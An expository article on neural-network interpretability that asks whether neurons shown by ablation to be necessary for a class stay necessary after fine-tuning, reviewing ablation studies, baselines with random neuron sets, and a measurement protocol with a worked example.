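# Do neurons that are necessary for a class stay necessary after fine-tuning?

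## Background: neurons, classes and fine-tuning

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through layers of small computing units called neurons. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, often test what a few neurons contribute by switching them off. If the network then fails on one kind of input but works as before on the rest, they conclude that it depended on those neurons for that kind of input. This conclusion applies to the network as it was when tested. Many networks are trained further afterwards, and the conclusion may then no longer fully hold.

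Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran such a test on VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone reduced its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, then removed the top twenty by forcing their outputs to zero. Accuracy on ski resorts fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy over all 365 scenes barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%, where guessing would score 0.27%. When they instead removed the other 492 neurons, the network still scored 77.7% on ski resorts.

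Suppose a travel company trains this classifier further on its own holiday photographs. Later, an engineer who wants the network to stop labelling ski resorts deletes the twenty neurons on the old list. Bau and colleagues did no retraining, so their experiment doesn't show whether this will work. The network may still need those twenty neurons to recognise ski resorts, or it may now use other neurons for that, in which case she may have damaged something else.

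### Neurons, classes and ablation

A neuron is one hidden unit of a network. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, it is a channel, which is one learned filter that passes over the picture and outputs a number at every position. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, it is one unit of the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every word or word fragment separately. A neuron is identified by its layer and index. For example, neuron 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 responds to aeroplanes. Some researchers use the term more broadly. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) counts any single output dimension of any component as a neuron, which gives 768 neurons for one layer block of the language model BERT.

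A class is a category of inputs or behaviour that a researcher can score separately, such as an image label or a grammatical construct. Per-class accuracy is the share of inputs from that class that the network gets right, and overall accuracy can hide large changes in it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed one neuron that responds to beds from AlexNet, an image classifier, trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes of equal size, a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or about 0.06 of a point.

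Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation (the number it outputs for a given input) with zero, its average, or its value on another input. A set of neurons is necessary for a class when ablating it harms the model's performance on that class clearly more than ablating random sets of the same size from the same layers. The random sets serve as a baseline because ablating any neurons may do some harm.

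### Kinds of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a network further, usually on new data, starting from its existing weights (the adjustable numbers on the connections between neurons). The term covers several procedures, which differ in how they can change a neuron's role.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Training only the last layer and freezing the rest takes less compute. Each hidden neuron then has the same activation for a given input as before, and fine-tuning can change only how strongly the output layer uses it. A neuron can still stop being necessary if the new output layer relies on other neurons instead.

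Low-rank adapters also freeze the original weights, but they add a small trainable correction to some of the weight matrices. A matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 correction needs only 65,536. Adding $BA$ can still change every entry of $W$, so every neuron fed by that matrix may respond differently afterwards.

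The terms "continued pretraining" and "learning classes in sequence" describe the data more than the weights. Continued pretraining gives a language model more raw text, often from a new field such as medicine, and keeps the original task of predicting the next word fragment. Supervised fine-tuning instead uses chosen pairs of inputs and desired outputs. Learning classes in sequence means training the network on some classes, then on others, often without showing it examples of the earlier ones again. The network is then at real risk of forgetting the old classes, because nothing in the new data trains it to keep them.

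Supervised fine-tuning may change a model only slightly. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a dominant view, the surface alignment hypothesis, that this training mostly brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. Evidence for it includes the observations that about a thousand examples can be enough and that outputs change mainly in words that carry style. If the hypothesis is right, neurons used for a class before fine-tuning should often still be used for it afterward. But these observations concern a model's outputs, and a model can produce the same outputs with different neurons.

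### Why one neuron can be tested twice

Comparing single neurons across networks is usually a bad idea. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. A neuron's index therefore can't be used to find its counterpart in a network that started from different random weights. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, review work on such pairs of networks, in which groups of neurons carried overlapping information although the individual neurons differed. To compare individual neurons anyway, researchers first have to match them. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) does this by correlating their activity and requiring the correlation to exceed a baseline by a cut-off such as 0.4 or 0.6.

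Fine-tuning avoids the problem because it adjusts the existing weights without reordering the neurons. Neuron 150 after fine-tuning is the same neuron with altered weights, so a researcher can ablate it in both networks and compare the drops in accuracy. This assumes that the class can still be scored. If the travel company replaces the output layer with one that has no label for ski resorts, the researcher can't measure accuracy on that class and must train a new readout or choose another test.

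Measurements suggest that activations often change little during fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared a language model's hidden activations before and after 1,600 training steps on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from the other. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was 0.996 at layer 7 and 0.962 at layer 22, so it is reasonable to compare the two networks coordinate by coordinate. But in a vector of 2,000 equally large activations, setting twenty to zero still leaves a cosine similarity of 0.995. A change that would ruin the recognition of ski resorts might therefore lower the similarity only slightly.

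### Selectivity is not necessity: the studies of 2018 to 2023

The obvious way to look for the neurons behind a class is to look for those that respond to it most. This property is selectivity, and Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured it with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

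Here $\mu_{max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on ski resorts and 1 elsewhere scores 0.5, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then ablated neurons one at a time to test whether removing the more selective ones did more damage. In a network trained on handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated.

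Morcos and colleagues had measured how removing neurons affected the network's overall performance. Zhou and colleagues responded by measuring accuracy on each class. In AlexNet, removing a more selective neuron tended to do more damage to the class it affected most. The effect was clearer when they removed neurons in groups. Removing the five neurons most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups made a negligible difference. The link between a neuron's selectivity and its importance to a class remained in dispute. Barrett and colleagues, including Morcos, reported a correlation of about 0.22 and called it relatively weak, since many highly selective neurons did not matter for any class.

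Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, thought ablation was the wrong way to test whether selectivity matters. It shows only the effect of removing a neuron from a network that trained with it, and redundancy (other neurons able to do the same job) can mask even that. They instead added the average selectivity of all neurons to the training objective, with an adjustable factor that could reward or penalise it. Penalising selectivity in ResNet18, an image classifier, reduced the average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 20, and accuracy fell by roughly two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity made both networks perform worse. They also found that penalising selectivity had reduced it rather than merely shifting it from single neurons to combinations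 of neurons. Meta AI (2020), where the two worked, explained the issue to a general audience by asking whether selectivity is part of a car's engine or part of its exhaust.

This result shows that training can produce a good classifier without selective neurons. But a classifier that already has such neurons may still fail if they are removed without further training. VGG-16 could presumably have learned to recognize ski resorts some other way, yet it fails on them when the twenty neurons are removed. Fine-tuning falls between the two experiments, because the network starts out relying on certain neurons and further training can reduce that reliance.

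Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, came closest to studying that process. They followed ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, through 90 passes over its training data (epochs). Selectivity rose sharply in the first epochs, then fell in the early and middle layers. Ablating the selective neurons in those layers did more damage in the first epochs than later, but ablating random neurons did even more damage at every point. Selective neurons were more important than random ones throughout training only in the last block of layers. Penalising selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training reduced final accuracy, but starting the penalty at epoch 5 left the network almost as accurate as one trained without it.

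So the importance of a kind of neuron can change during training. The study is less relevant to the engineer's problem than it seems, because it concerns selective neurons as a group and accuracy over all classes, not one fixed set of neurons and the class that depends on them.

These older experiments used image classifiers that are small by present standards, and none of them fine-tuned a trained network. Newer work has found mixed results on whether selective neurons are also necessary. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examines neurons whose activity helps to separate machine-written from human text. For five of six text generators, ablating the selected neurons hardly lowered a detector's accuracy, and for all but one of the six, the loss was about the same as from ablating random sets. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), however, switching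 off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz changed an audio model's genre labels more than switching off 26 random ones. Selectivity is therefore a good reason to test whether a neuron is necessary, but it isn't enough to show that it is.

### What can happen to the twenty neurons

After the travel company's training, the engineer could find any of four situations, or a mixture of them.

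- The same neurons stay necessary. Ablating the twenty still ruins the recognition of ski resorts, and the old list is safe to use. The retention ratio, which compares the damage after fine-tuning with the damage before it, is then close to 1.

- The function moves to other neurons. Ablating the old twenty does no more harm than ablating random neurons, but a fresh search finds another small set that the class now depends on. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. In the language model Mistral-7B, maps of the important components drawn up before fine-tuning matched the fine-tuned model less well than maps from a method built to predict the change.

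- Dependence spreads out. The network still recognises ski resorts, and no small set of neurons is decisive any more. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that medically fine-tuned language models withstood the ablation of their top 1% of neurons better than the models they came from. That experiment picked neurons by average activation, so the function could also have moved to less active ones.

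- The network loses the class. Suppose accuracy on ski resorts is down to 52% before the engineer has ablated anything. Guessing scores 50%, so ablation has only two points left to take away, and the twenty neurons will look harmless whatever they do. She has to check the fine-tuned network's accuracy on the class first, or she will mistake forgetting for a function that has moved.

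## Showing that neurons are necessary for a class

Before the engineer can ask whether the twenty neurons are still necessary, someone has to show that they were necessary before fine-tuning. The test uses a single network with fixed weights. The researcher chooses a set of candidate neurons, ablates them together, scores the network on the target class and on the other classes, and repeats the ablation and scoring with random sets of neurons. Researchers who make different choices at any of these steps can reach opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

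### Choosing the candidates

Even a single layer of 512 neurons has more than $10^{35}$ different sets of twenty, so researchers cannot test every set and need a way to shortlist candidates.

Selectivity is a cheap guide because it requires only recordings of activity. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* measures it by entropy. For each class $c$, let $P_c$ be the share of that class's inputs on which the neuron is active. Dividing each $P_c$ by the sum over all classes gives proportions $p_c$, and the score is

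$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

With ten music genres, a neuron active equally often in all of them scores 2.30. One active in only two genres, equally often, scores 0.69, and one active in a single genre scores 0. For most of its datasets, the study considered only the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores and picked from these the ones active most often for a given class.

However, choosing neurons by selectivity alone can pick the wrong ones. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) sorted the neurons in each layer of AlexNet into sixteen equal groups by their selectivity for a class and their average activity. They then ablated one group at a time by setting its activations to zero, and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all classes. Ablating the group that was both most selective and most active generally did far more damage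 than ablating neighbouring groups. It also did the most damage in three other image classifiers, although other groups also mattered in two of them. Part of this effect may come from the ablation method, because setting activations to zero changes a very active neuron more than a quiet one.

A gradient-based estimate takes account of how the network uses a neuron. Suppose the researcher scores the network by its margin $m$, which is how far its score for the correct answer exceeds its score for an alternative. One backward pass through the network gives, for every neuron at once, the rate $\partial m/\partial a$ at which the margin changes with the activation $a$. Setting the neuron to zero should then lower the margin by about

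$$a \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

If a neuron outputs 4 and each unit of output adds 0.5 to the margin, the predicted drop from setting the output to zero is 2. This estimate assumes that the margin changes linearly with the neuron's output, so it can be far off when the effect levels out. Some methods therefore average the gradient over several points between the original activation and its replacement.

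The list depends heavily on the method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two such methods to five language models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. Of the neurons on at least one of the two lists for a task, an average of only 16% were on both.

The most direct way to show that a neuron is necessary for a class is to ablate it alone and measure what happens. This gives the neuron's true effect, but it takes a separate run for every neuron and misses neurons that back each other up. If two neurons carry the same signal and either one is enough, removing only one does nothing. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, combined ablation with gradient estimates. For each question, he took the six neurons with the largest measured effects and then the next six by gradient estimate, so that a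 neuron with a weak individual effect could still be included. As he points out, both criteria favour neurons that matter individually, so his lists may still lack neurons that matter only in combination.

However a researcher chooses neurons, she should test the ablation on inputs she didn't use to choose them. Some neurons will look important on any sample by luck, and testing on the same sample would count that luck as evidence. Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples of each task to choose neurons and 200 others to measure the damage.

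### What zero, mean and resampling ablation remove

Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every ski resort and 3 on every other scene, and one photograph in 365 shows a ski resort. The neuron's average output is then about 3.005.

Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on photographs of ski resorts and 3 on all others. Zero ablation sets its output to 0, which removes the information about ski resorts but also the steady signal of 3 that later layers received on every photograph during training. If the network then fails, either loss could be the reason.

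Mean ablation lowers the output by about 2 on ski resorts and leaves it almost unchanged elsewhere, because it removes the differences between inputs and keeps the average. But the average can be a value the neuron never outputs. For example, a neuron that outputs only 0 or 10, equally often, has an average of 5.

Resampling ablation replaces the neuron's value with the value it had on another input. In the ski example, that value would nearly always be 3. This method also breaks the link between the neuron and the current photograph, but it uses only values that the neuron actually takes. The researcher has to choose which inputs to take the values from. Values from a photograph of another ski resort would preserve the information about the class, while values from a photograph of a beach would remove it and might add evidence for beaches.

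Copying activations from one chosen input is usually called activation patching. Copying a whole group of neurons from the same input keeps their values consistent with each other. If a researcher sets fifty neurons to their averages, or takes each value from a different photograph, she may create a combination that no real photograph would produce. The network might then fail because the combination is unusual, even if it didn't need the information in those neurons.

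In image classifiers whose neurons output zero when inactive, zero is at least a value that a neuron normally takes. For a neuron that is inactive on most photographs, zero and mean ablation may be almost the same. In a language model, a neuron can have an activation far from zero on every input of a given kind, so the two methods can give very different results.

### Scoring the damage against random sets

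A researcher can score the damage by accuracy or by margin. Accuracy changes only when an answer changes, but the margin can shrink while the answer stays correct. Scoring the other classes as well shows whether these neurons are necessary for ski resorts in particular or for everything the network does.

Li and Subramani express the comparison with random neurons as a formula:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{random}} - \text{acc}_{\text{chosen}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{intact}}}$$

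Suppose the intact network classifies 80% of a class correctly. Accuracy falls to 40% when the chosen neurons are ablated, and to 76% on average when random sets are ablated. The excess effect is the harm from ablating the chosen set minus the average harm from ablating random sets, or 36 points. Necessity is the excess effect divided by the intact accuracy, which is 36/80, or 0.45. Li and Subramani draw the random neurons from outside the chosen set and match them to it in number and type.

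The number of random sets matters too. If the chosen set were no different from a random one, it would still do more damage than a single random set half of the time, more than all three of three random sets a quarter of the time, and more than all twenty of twenty about 5% of the time. Yavuz used one random set per question. That comparison can still be convincing if the gap is very large or recurs across many questions, but it can't show how much random sets differ from each other.

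### Tests on image and audio classes

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the whole test on a small convolutional network with 224 filters, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They ranked the filters by an entropy-based measure of selectivity and, for each class, kept only those whose strongest response was to that class, so a filter that responded most to cats and second most to dogs would be left off the dog list.

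They then set the top eight filters for a class to zero and scored the network on test images of that class that it had previously classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Averaged over the ten classes, it fell to 61.7%. Ablating eight random filters lowered it by only 3.6 points, averaged over three random draws, so the excess effect was 34.7 points. Because the test left out images that the network had originally got wrong, ablation could only lower accuracy, and the drop isn't the same as a drop in ordinary accuracy. The comparison is still fair, since the same applies to the random filters. The paper gives the number of images per class as 100 in its text and as 1,000 in a table, so the precision of the results for single classes is unclear.

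The excess effect grew from 11.2 points with three filters to 25.3 with five and 34.7 with eight, which suggests that each class depended on a group of filters rather than a single decisive one. For deer, however, the excess effect of eight filters was only 4.7 points. Chouman and colleagues note that deer had the smallest pool of selective filters, 24 compared with 29 to 57 for the other classes. The evidence of necessity is therefore strong for the average class but weak for deer, so a researcher interested in one class should check the result for that class.

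They also tried the reverse, multiplying the activations of a class's eight filters by 30, 50 or 70. This made the network assign that class to an image of something else in 76.3% of 270 trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. The result is evidence that the filters are sufficient to produce the label, but not that the network needs them. Such large activations are also presumably far outside the normal range.

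*What Do Neurons Listen To?* tested a bigger network, an audio transformer with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, whose output a simple classifier sorts into classes. The study found 22 neurons specific to both anger and happiness in CREMA-D, a set of 7,438 recordings of acted emotional speech, and 26 specific to both classical music and jazz in GTZAN, a set of 1,000 music clips in ten genres. It then set these neurons to zero and compared the result with zeroing the same number of random ones.

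On CREMA-D, disabling the neurons lowered accuracy for anger and happiness and changed little for the other emotions, as expected if the neurons are necessary for those two classes. The paper shows the size of the drop only in a chart. Disabling random neurons did smaller, scattered damage. The GTZAN result is harder to interpret. The intact network had classified every classical and jazz clip correctly, and the paper describes an improvement for country and pop when the 26 neurons were disabled. It suggests that the network had relied too much on these neurons and had misclassified some clips as a result. Disabling random neurons changed nothing, but an improvement for country and pop isn't evidence that the 26 neurons are necessary for classical or jazz.

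### A steady signal can pass the test

Both of these studies used zero ablation. Yavuz's first experiment shows why such results need careful interpretation. He asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two lettered options such as Paris and Stockholm. He then zeroed twelve selected neurons at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The margin between the correct letter and the other one fell by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. Zeroing the selected neurons also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

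Yavuz then replaced the activations of these neurons with those from other capital questions, and the margin changed by about 1% at most. Mean ablation also had almost no effect, because the activations hardly varied. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed by only 0.12 from their average on other questions. Zeroing the neurons removed a nearly constant signal that contributes to the model's margin, and he found no evidence that this signal carries anything specific to Paris or Stockholm.

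If the class is defined as "capital questions with two options", it is fair to say that the model's margin depends on the twelve neurons under zero ablation. But it would be a mistake to conclude that these neurons store the model's information about capitals.

Scoring the other classes doesn't always prevent this mistake. A neuron in the travel company's classifier might output 3 on every photograph and add to the score for ski resorts. Zeroing it would lower that score on every photograph, so the network would miss some ski resorts but do as well as before, or slightly better, on the other classes. The neuron would appear to be necessary for ski resorts and specific to them, although its output is the same for every class. Resampling would reveal the mistake, because it would replace the 3 with another 3 and leave the scores unchanged.

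Zero ablation sometimes leads to the same conclusion as other kinds of ablation. In a later experiment on a slightly larger model, Yavuz found that replacing another group of neurons' activations with ones from unrelated questions did about as much damage as setting them to zero. Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. But a researcher can't know whether zero ablation is misleading until she has tried a second kind.

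### Different neurons can produce the same effect

A set of neurons can also pass the test when other sets would pass it too. Yavuz's second experiment follows up a demonstration in which the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a much larger model and changed its answer to a Lion King riddle from Scar to Simba. Yavuz wrote twenty questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar.

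One experiment on three small language models selected twelve neurons for each question that a model could answer, then replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate name, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of twelve random neurons never had this effect.

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so he tested every subset. The smallest one that changed the preferred answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, he found two subsets that shared no neurons and could each change the answer. Two researchers could therefore correctly report completely different lists of neurons that control the same answer.

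If a new search for necessary neurons finds different ones in the fine-tuned network, the function may have moved to them. But those neurons might also have passed the same test in the original network, if anyone had tested them there.

The original margin seemed to matter. Non-overlapping subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. When the right answer leads by only a little, there may be several ways to overturn it. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs independent checking. Much of the patching's effect also came from disrupting the correct answer rather than from inserting the intermediate name, since activations from an unrelated two-step question typically cut the margin by 85% to 92%.

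### Redundancy can hide neurons that carry the information

The test can also fail in the opposite direction and make informative neurons look useless. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two neurons carry exactly the same information about a class. If later layers use only the second neuron, ablating the first has no effect, even though the network depends entirely on the information in that neuron. Ablating the second destroys performance, even though the first still carries the same information.

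Jiang's experiments concern directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. He trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations, and deleted the direction it used. A newly trained probe then predicted the property about as well as before. In one network, accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after it. He then kept deleting directions until no linear probe could predict the property better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy as a result, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%. Deleting a single direction was therefore a poor test of whether the models needed the information.

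The same kind of redundancy explains why ablation hardly affected the detector in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*. The detector is a separate classifier that reads 9,216 activations from BERT, each of which counts as a neuron here. For each text generator, the researchers replaced between 53 and 92 selected neurons with their averages. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for every generator except Cohere, whose texts were the hardest to detect. For Cohere, accuracy fell by 1.06 points, compared with 0.06 for random sets of neurons.

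Yet the selected neurons did carry information about whether a text was machine-written. A detector that used only the 45 to 62 most consistently selected neurons for each generator was right 86.5% to 97.2% of the time. Copying the selected neurons' activations from a machine-written text into a human-written one changed the detector's verdict 10 to 16 times as often as copying those of random neurons, but still in only 1% to 8% of cases. The more than 9,000 other activations carried enough of the same information to make up for the selected ones when those were missing. This robustness probably comes partly from the detector, which uses all the activations at once. A network whose later layers use only a few of these neurons could be much more fragile.

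Such redundancy seems to be common in wide layers. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained new classifiers on random subsets of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer. Classifiers using 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Narrower layers had much less redundancy. Because they trained a new classifier for each subset, the result shows how widely the information is available, but the network's original output layer might still fail if it lost the other 80% of the neurons.

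Features can also contribute to a class without being necessary for it. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". He used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to extract directions from the activations, known as features. Some features were active mainly when one particular name was the right answer. Ablating one of them lowered the model's preference for its name by about 0.7 on average, from a margin of 3.8, and had almost no effect on sentences with other answers. But when he ablated fifteen such features together, the model still got 98.4% of the sentences right.

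Whether these features count as necessary depends on the score. Each one makes a clear and specific contribution to the margin, but the model can do without all fifteen when judged by accuracy. The features account for only 31% of the variation in the activations at that point in the network, so the same information could also have been encoded elsewhere.

Munigety also found that more selective features tended to have smaller effects when ablated, with a correlation of −0.56. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when he was the other person in the sentence, but ablating it lowered the margin by only 0.34. The feature for "Jane" was 19 times as active, and ablating it lowered the margin by 1.16. With only ten features, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance, so it is a weak reason to distrust selectivity.

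### Necessary for the class, but not for every input

A network may not use the same neurons to process every input in a class. To measure this, Li and Subramani listed the 10% of neurons with the highest estimated importance for each example of a task. They then kept the neurons that appeared on at least half of the lists. At the median, these shared neurons made up only about 4% of each example's list. When they did the same with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks), the shared components made up 78% to 89% of each list.

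Even so, on most tasks, ablating the shared neurons did much more damage than ablating random neurons. The damage was also specific to the task. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered accuracy on it by 27 to 29 points more than ablating another task's neurons. For whole components, the difference was only 1 to 5 points. The exception was the name-completion task that Munigety studied, where ablating the shared neurons left accuracy unchanged.

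So neurons can isolate a task much better than larger components, but a list for the whole task leaves out most of the neurons the model uses on each example. The lists here were also far longer than twenty neurons. These models have 229,000 to 350,000 neurons, so even 4% of an example's list is around a thousand. A short list for ski resorts may likewise capture what most ski resorts have in common, while particular photographs depend on many other neurons.

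### What a passed test licenses

Even a small change in the inputs can weaken the result, with no change to the weights. Munigety reworded his sentences so that they began "After Mary and Tom arrived at" and continued "it was Tom who handed". GPT-2 still solved them, and the features were still strongly active for their names. But ablating a feature lowered the margin by only 0.42 on average, compared with 0.89 on the original wording in the same series of tests. A monitor that checked only whether these features were active would have missed the difference.

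A passed test therefore supports a claim about one network, one range of inputs and one kind of ablation. Here, the claim is that zeroing the twenty neurons in the original VGG-16, on photographs like those in the test, ruins the recognition of ski resorts and barely changes overall accuracy. That is useful to an engineer who wants to switch off the label in this network. The test doesn't show whether the neurons carry information about snow or only a steady signal, or whether zeroing another twenty would have had the same effect. After the travel company fine-tunes the classifier, the engineer has to repeat the test with the same kind of ablation and the same photographs.

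## Measuring whether necessity survives fine-tuning

Suppose the engineer ablates the twenty neurons in the fine-tuned classifier and accuracy on ski resorts falls by 14 points. She can't conclude much from that drop alone. Further training may have made the whole network easier to damage, so that ablating almost any twenty neurons would lower accuracy as much. Or the class may now depend mainly on neurons she hasn't tried. To find out, she has to compare the drop with the drop from ablating the same neurons before fine-tuning, the drop from ablating random sets of twenty, and the drop from ablating the neurons that a new search identifies as most necessary.

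### The protocol

1. Before fine-tuning, the researcher selects neurons for the class, tests them against random sets and records their layers and indices. This list is the original set, and she never changes it afterwards.
2. After fine-tuning, she checks that the network still recognises the class, then ablates the original set again.
3. She draws a fresh random baseline by ablating random sets of the same size, from the same layers, in the fine-tuned network.
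4. She runs the same selection method on the fine-tuned network and ablates the neurons it finds, which are the reselected set.

Ablating the original set can do little harm after fine-tuning whether the function has moved to other neurons or spread across many. Selecting a new set from the fine-tuned model distinguishes these cases. But if ablating the new set does no more damage than ablating random sets, the selection method may have missed the neurons that the class depends on.

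The test photographs, the kind of ablation and the score should stay the same throughout. If the researcher also cares about the travel company's photographs, she can repeat the comparison on those in both networks.

The replacement values for activations are an exception. For mean ablation and resampling, the researcher should take them from the network she is testing. If a neuron's average output rises from 3 to 5 during fine-tuning, setting it to 3 afterward would lower that average, which mean ablation is supposed to preserve.

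### A worked example

If $H$ is the harm from ablation and a bar marks an average, the excess effect $E$ and the retention ratio $R$ of the original set are:

$$E = H_{\text{chosen}} - \overline{H}_{\text{random}} \qquad\qquad R = \frac{E_{\text{after}}}{E_{\text{before}}}$$

A ratio of 0 means the neurons now matter no more than random ones, and the ratio can exceed 1 if the class depends on them more after fine-tuning than before.

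In a hypothetical example, a network classifies 90% of a class correctly both before and after fine-tuning. A researcher tests 20 of the 512 neurons in one layer.

| Accuracy lost on the class (points) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original set of 20 neurons | 45 | 14 |
| Random sets of 20 neurons, average | 3 | 6 |
| Excess effect of the original set | 42 | 8 |

The retention ratio is 8/42, or 0.19. Ablating the reselected set after fine-tuning causes a 40-point drop, so its excess effect is 34 points. The class still depends on a small set of neurons, but mostly on different ones.

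The original and reselected sets still share six neurons. Two random sets of 20 neurons drawn from the same 512 would share 20 × 20/512, or 0.78, on average, and would share six or more only about once in 23,000 draws. A researcher who looked only at the overlap could report that the neurons had persisted far more than chance predicts, even though ablating the whole original set now does little more damage than ablating random neurons.

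Both findings can be true. The six shared neurons may still contribute to the class but do little without the fourteen new ones. Or the selection method may favour certain neurons regardless of what they do, for instance because they are very active. To investigate, the researcher can separately ablate the six shared neurons, the fourteen that dropped out and the fourteen new ones, and compare each group with random groups of the same size. Li and Subramani used this design to compare two tasks in one network, separately ablating the components shared by both tasks and those exclusive to each.

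A unit could fall from 40th to 60th in importance after fine-tuning and still be necessary, so counting how many units stay in the top fifty doesn't measure whether necessity survives. *Beyond Static Interpretability* scores its maps partly by how many of their fifty most important units are also among the fifty most important in the fine-tuned model, which is a reasonable way to score a prediction of which units will matter most.

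### How unusual is the damage?

The average harm from random sets doesn't show how much they differ from each other. In the example, 7 of 99 random sets cost the fine-tuned network at least 14 points, as much as the original set. The rank-based p-value expresses this as

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{m + 1}$$

where $m$ is the number of random sets and $b$ is the number that do at least as much harm as the chosen set. Here $p$ is (1 + 7)/(99 + 1), or 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

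If the original set were only another random draw, there would be 100 random sets in all, and the original would be equally likely to take any place when the researcher ranks them by harm. Its chance of coming eighth or higher would be 8 in 100. The formula adds 1 to the numerator and the denominator to count the original set.

Many researchers leave it out and report $b/m$. This makes little difference in the example, where it gives 7/99, or 0.07. But if no random set did as much harm, $b/m$ would be zero, which would mean that such a result could never occur by chance. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, studied this mistake in genetics, where researchers shuffle the labels of their samples to see what chance alone produces. By their formula, a test that uses $b/m$ with 20 random draws and a threshold of 5% gives a false positive 9.5% of the time. They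 also point out that in a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles for each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests would remove them. A researcher who tested all 365 scene classes against 99 random sets each would expect three or four such zeros by chance.

With $m$ random sets, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(m+1)$, so 19 sets are just enough to reach 0.05 for one class. When several classes are tested, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so ten classes need a p-value of 0.005 and at least 199 random sets, and 365 classes need at least 7,299. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) used 320 random sets for each of 16 Python constructs, which is enough because 1/321 is slightly below 0.05/16.

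The p-value also doesn't account for the choice of test photographs. With 100 photographs of a class, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so an excess effect of 8 points could look quite different on another 100. The researcher can repeatedly draw 100 photographs with replacement from her original 100 and recalculate the retention ratio each time. The spread of these ratios shows how precise her estimate is. Yavuz resampled his questions this way to calculate intervals for his effects.

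### What the random sets should have in common with the chosen set

A comparison with random neurons is only informative if they resemble the chosen neurons in ways unrelated to the class. At minimum, the random set should have the same number of neurons in each layer as the chosen set. Researchers usually also draw the random neurons from outside the chosen set. Without this restriction, if 20 of 512 neurons were chosen, a random set of 20 would share an average of 0.78 neurons with the chosen set, and the baseline would include some of the effect it is supposed to exclude.

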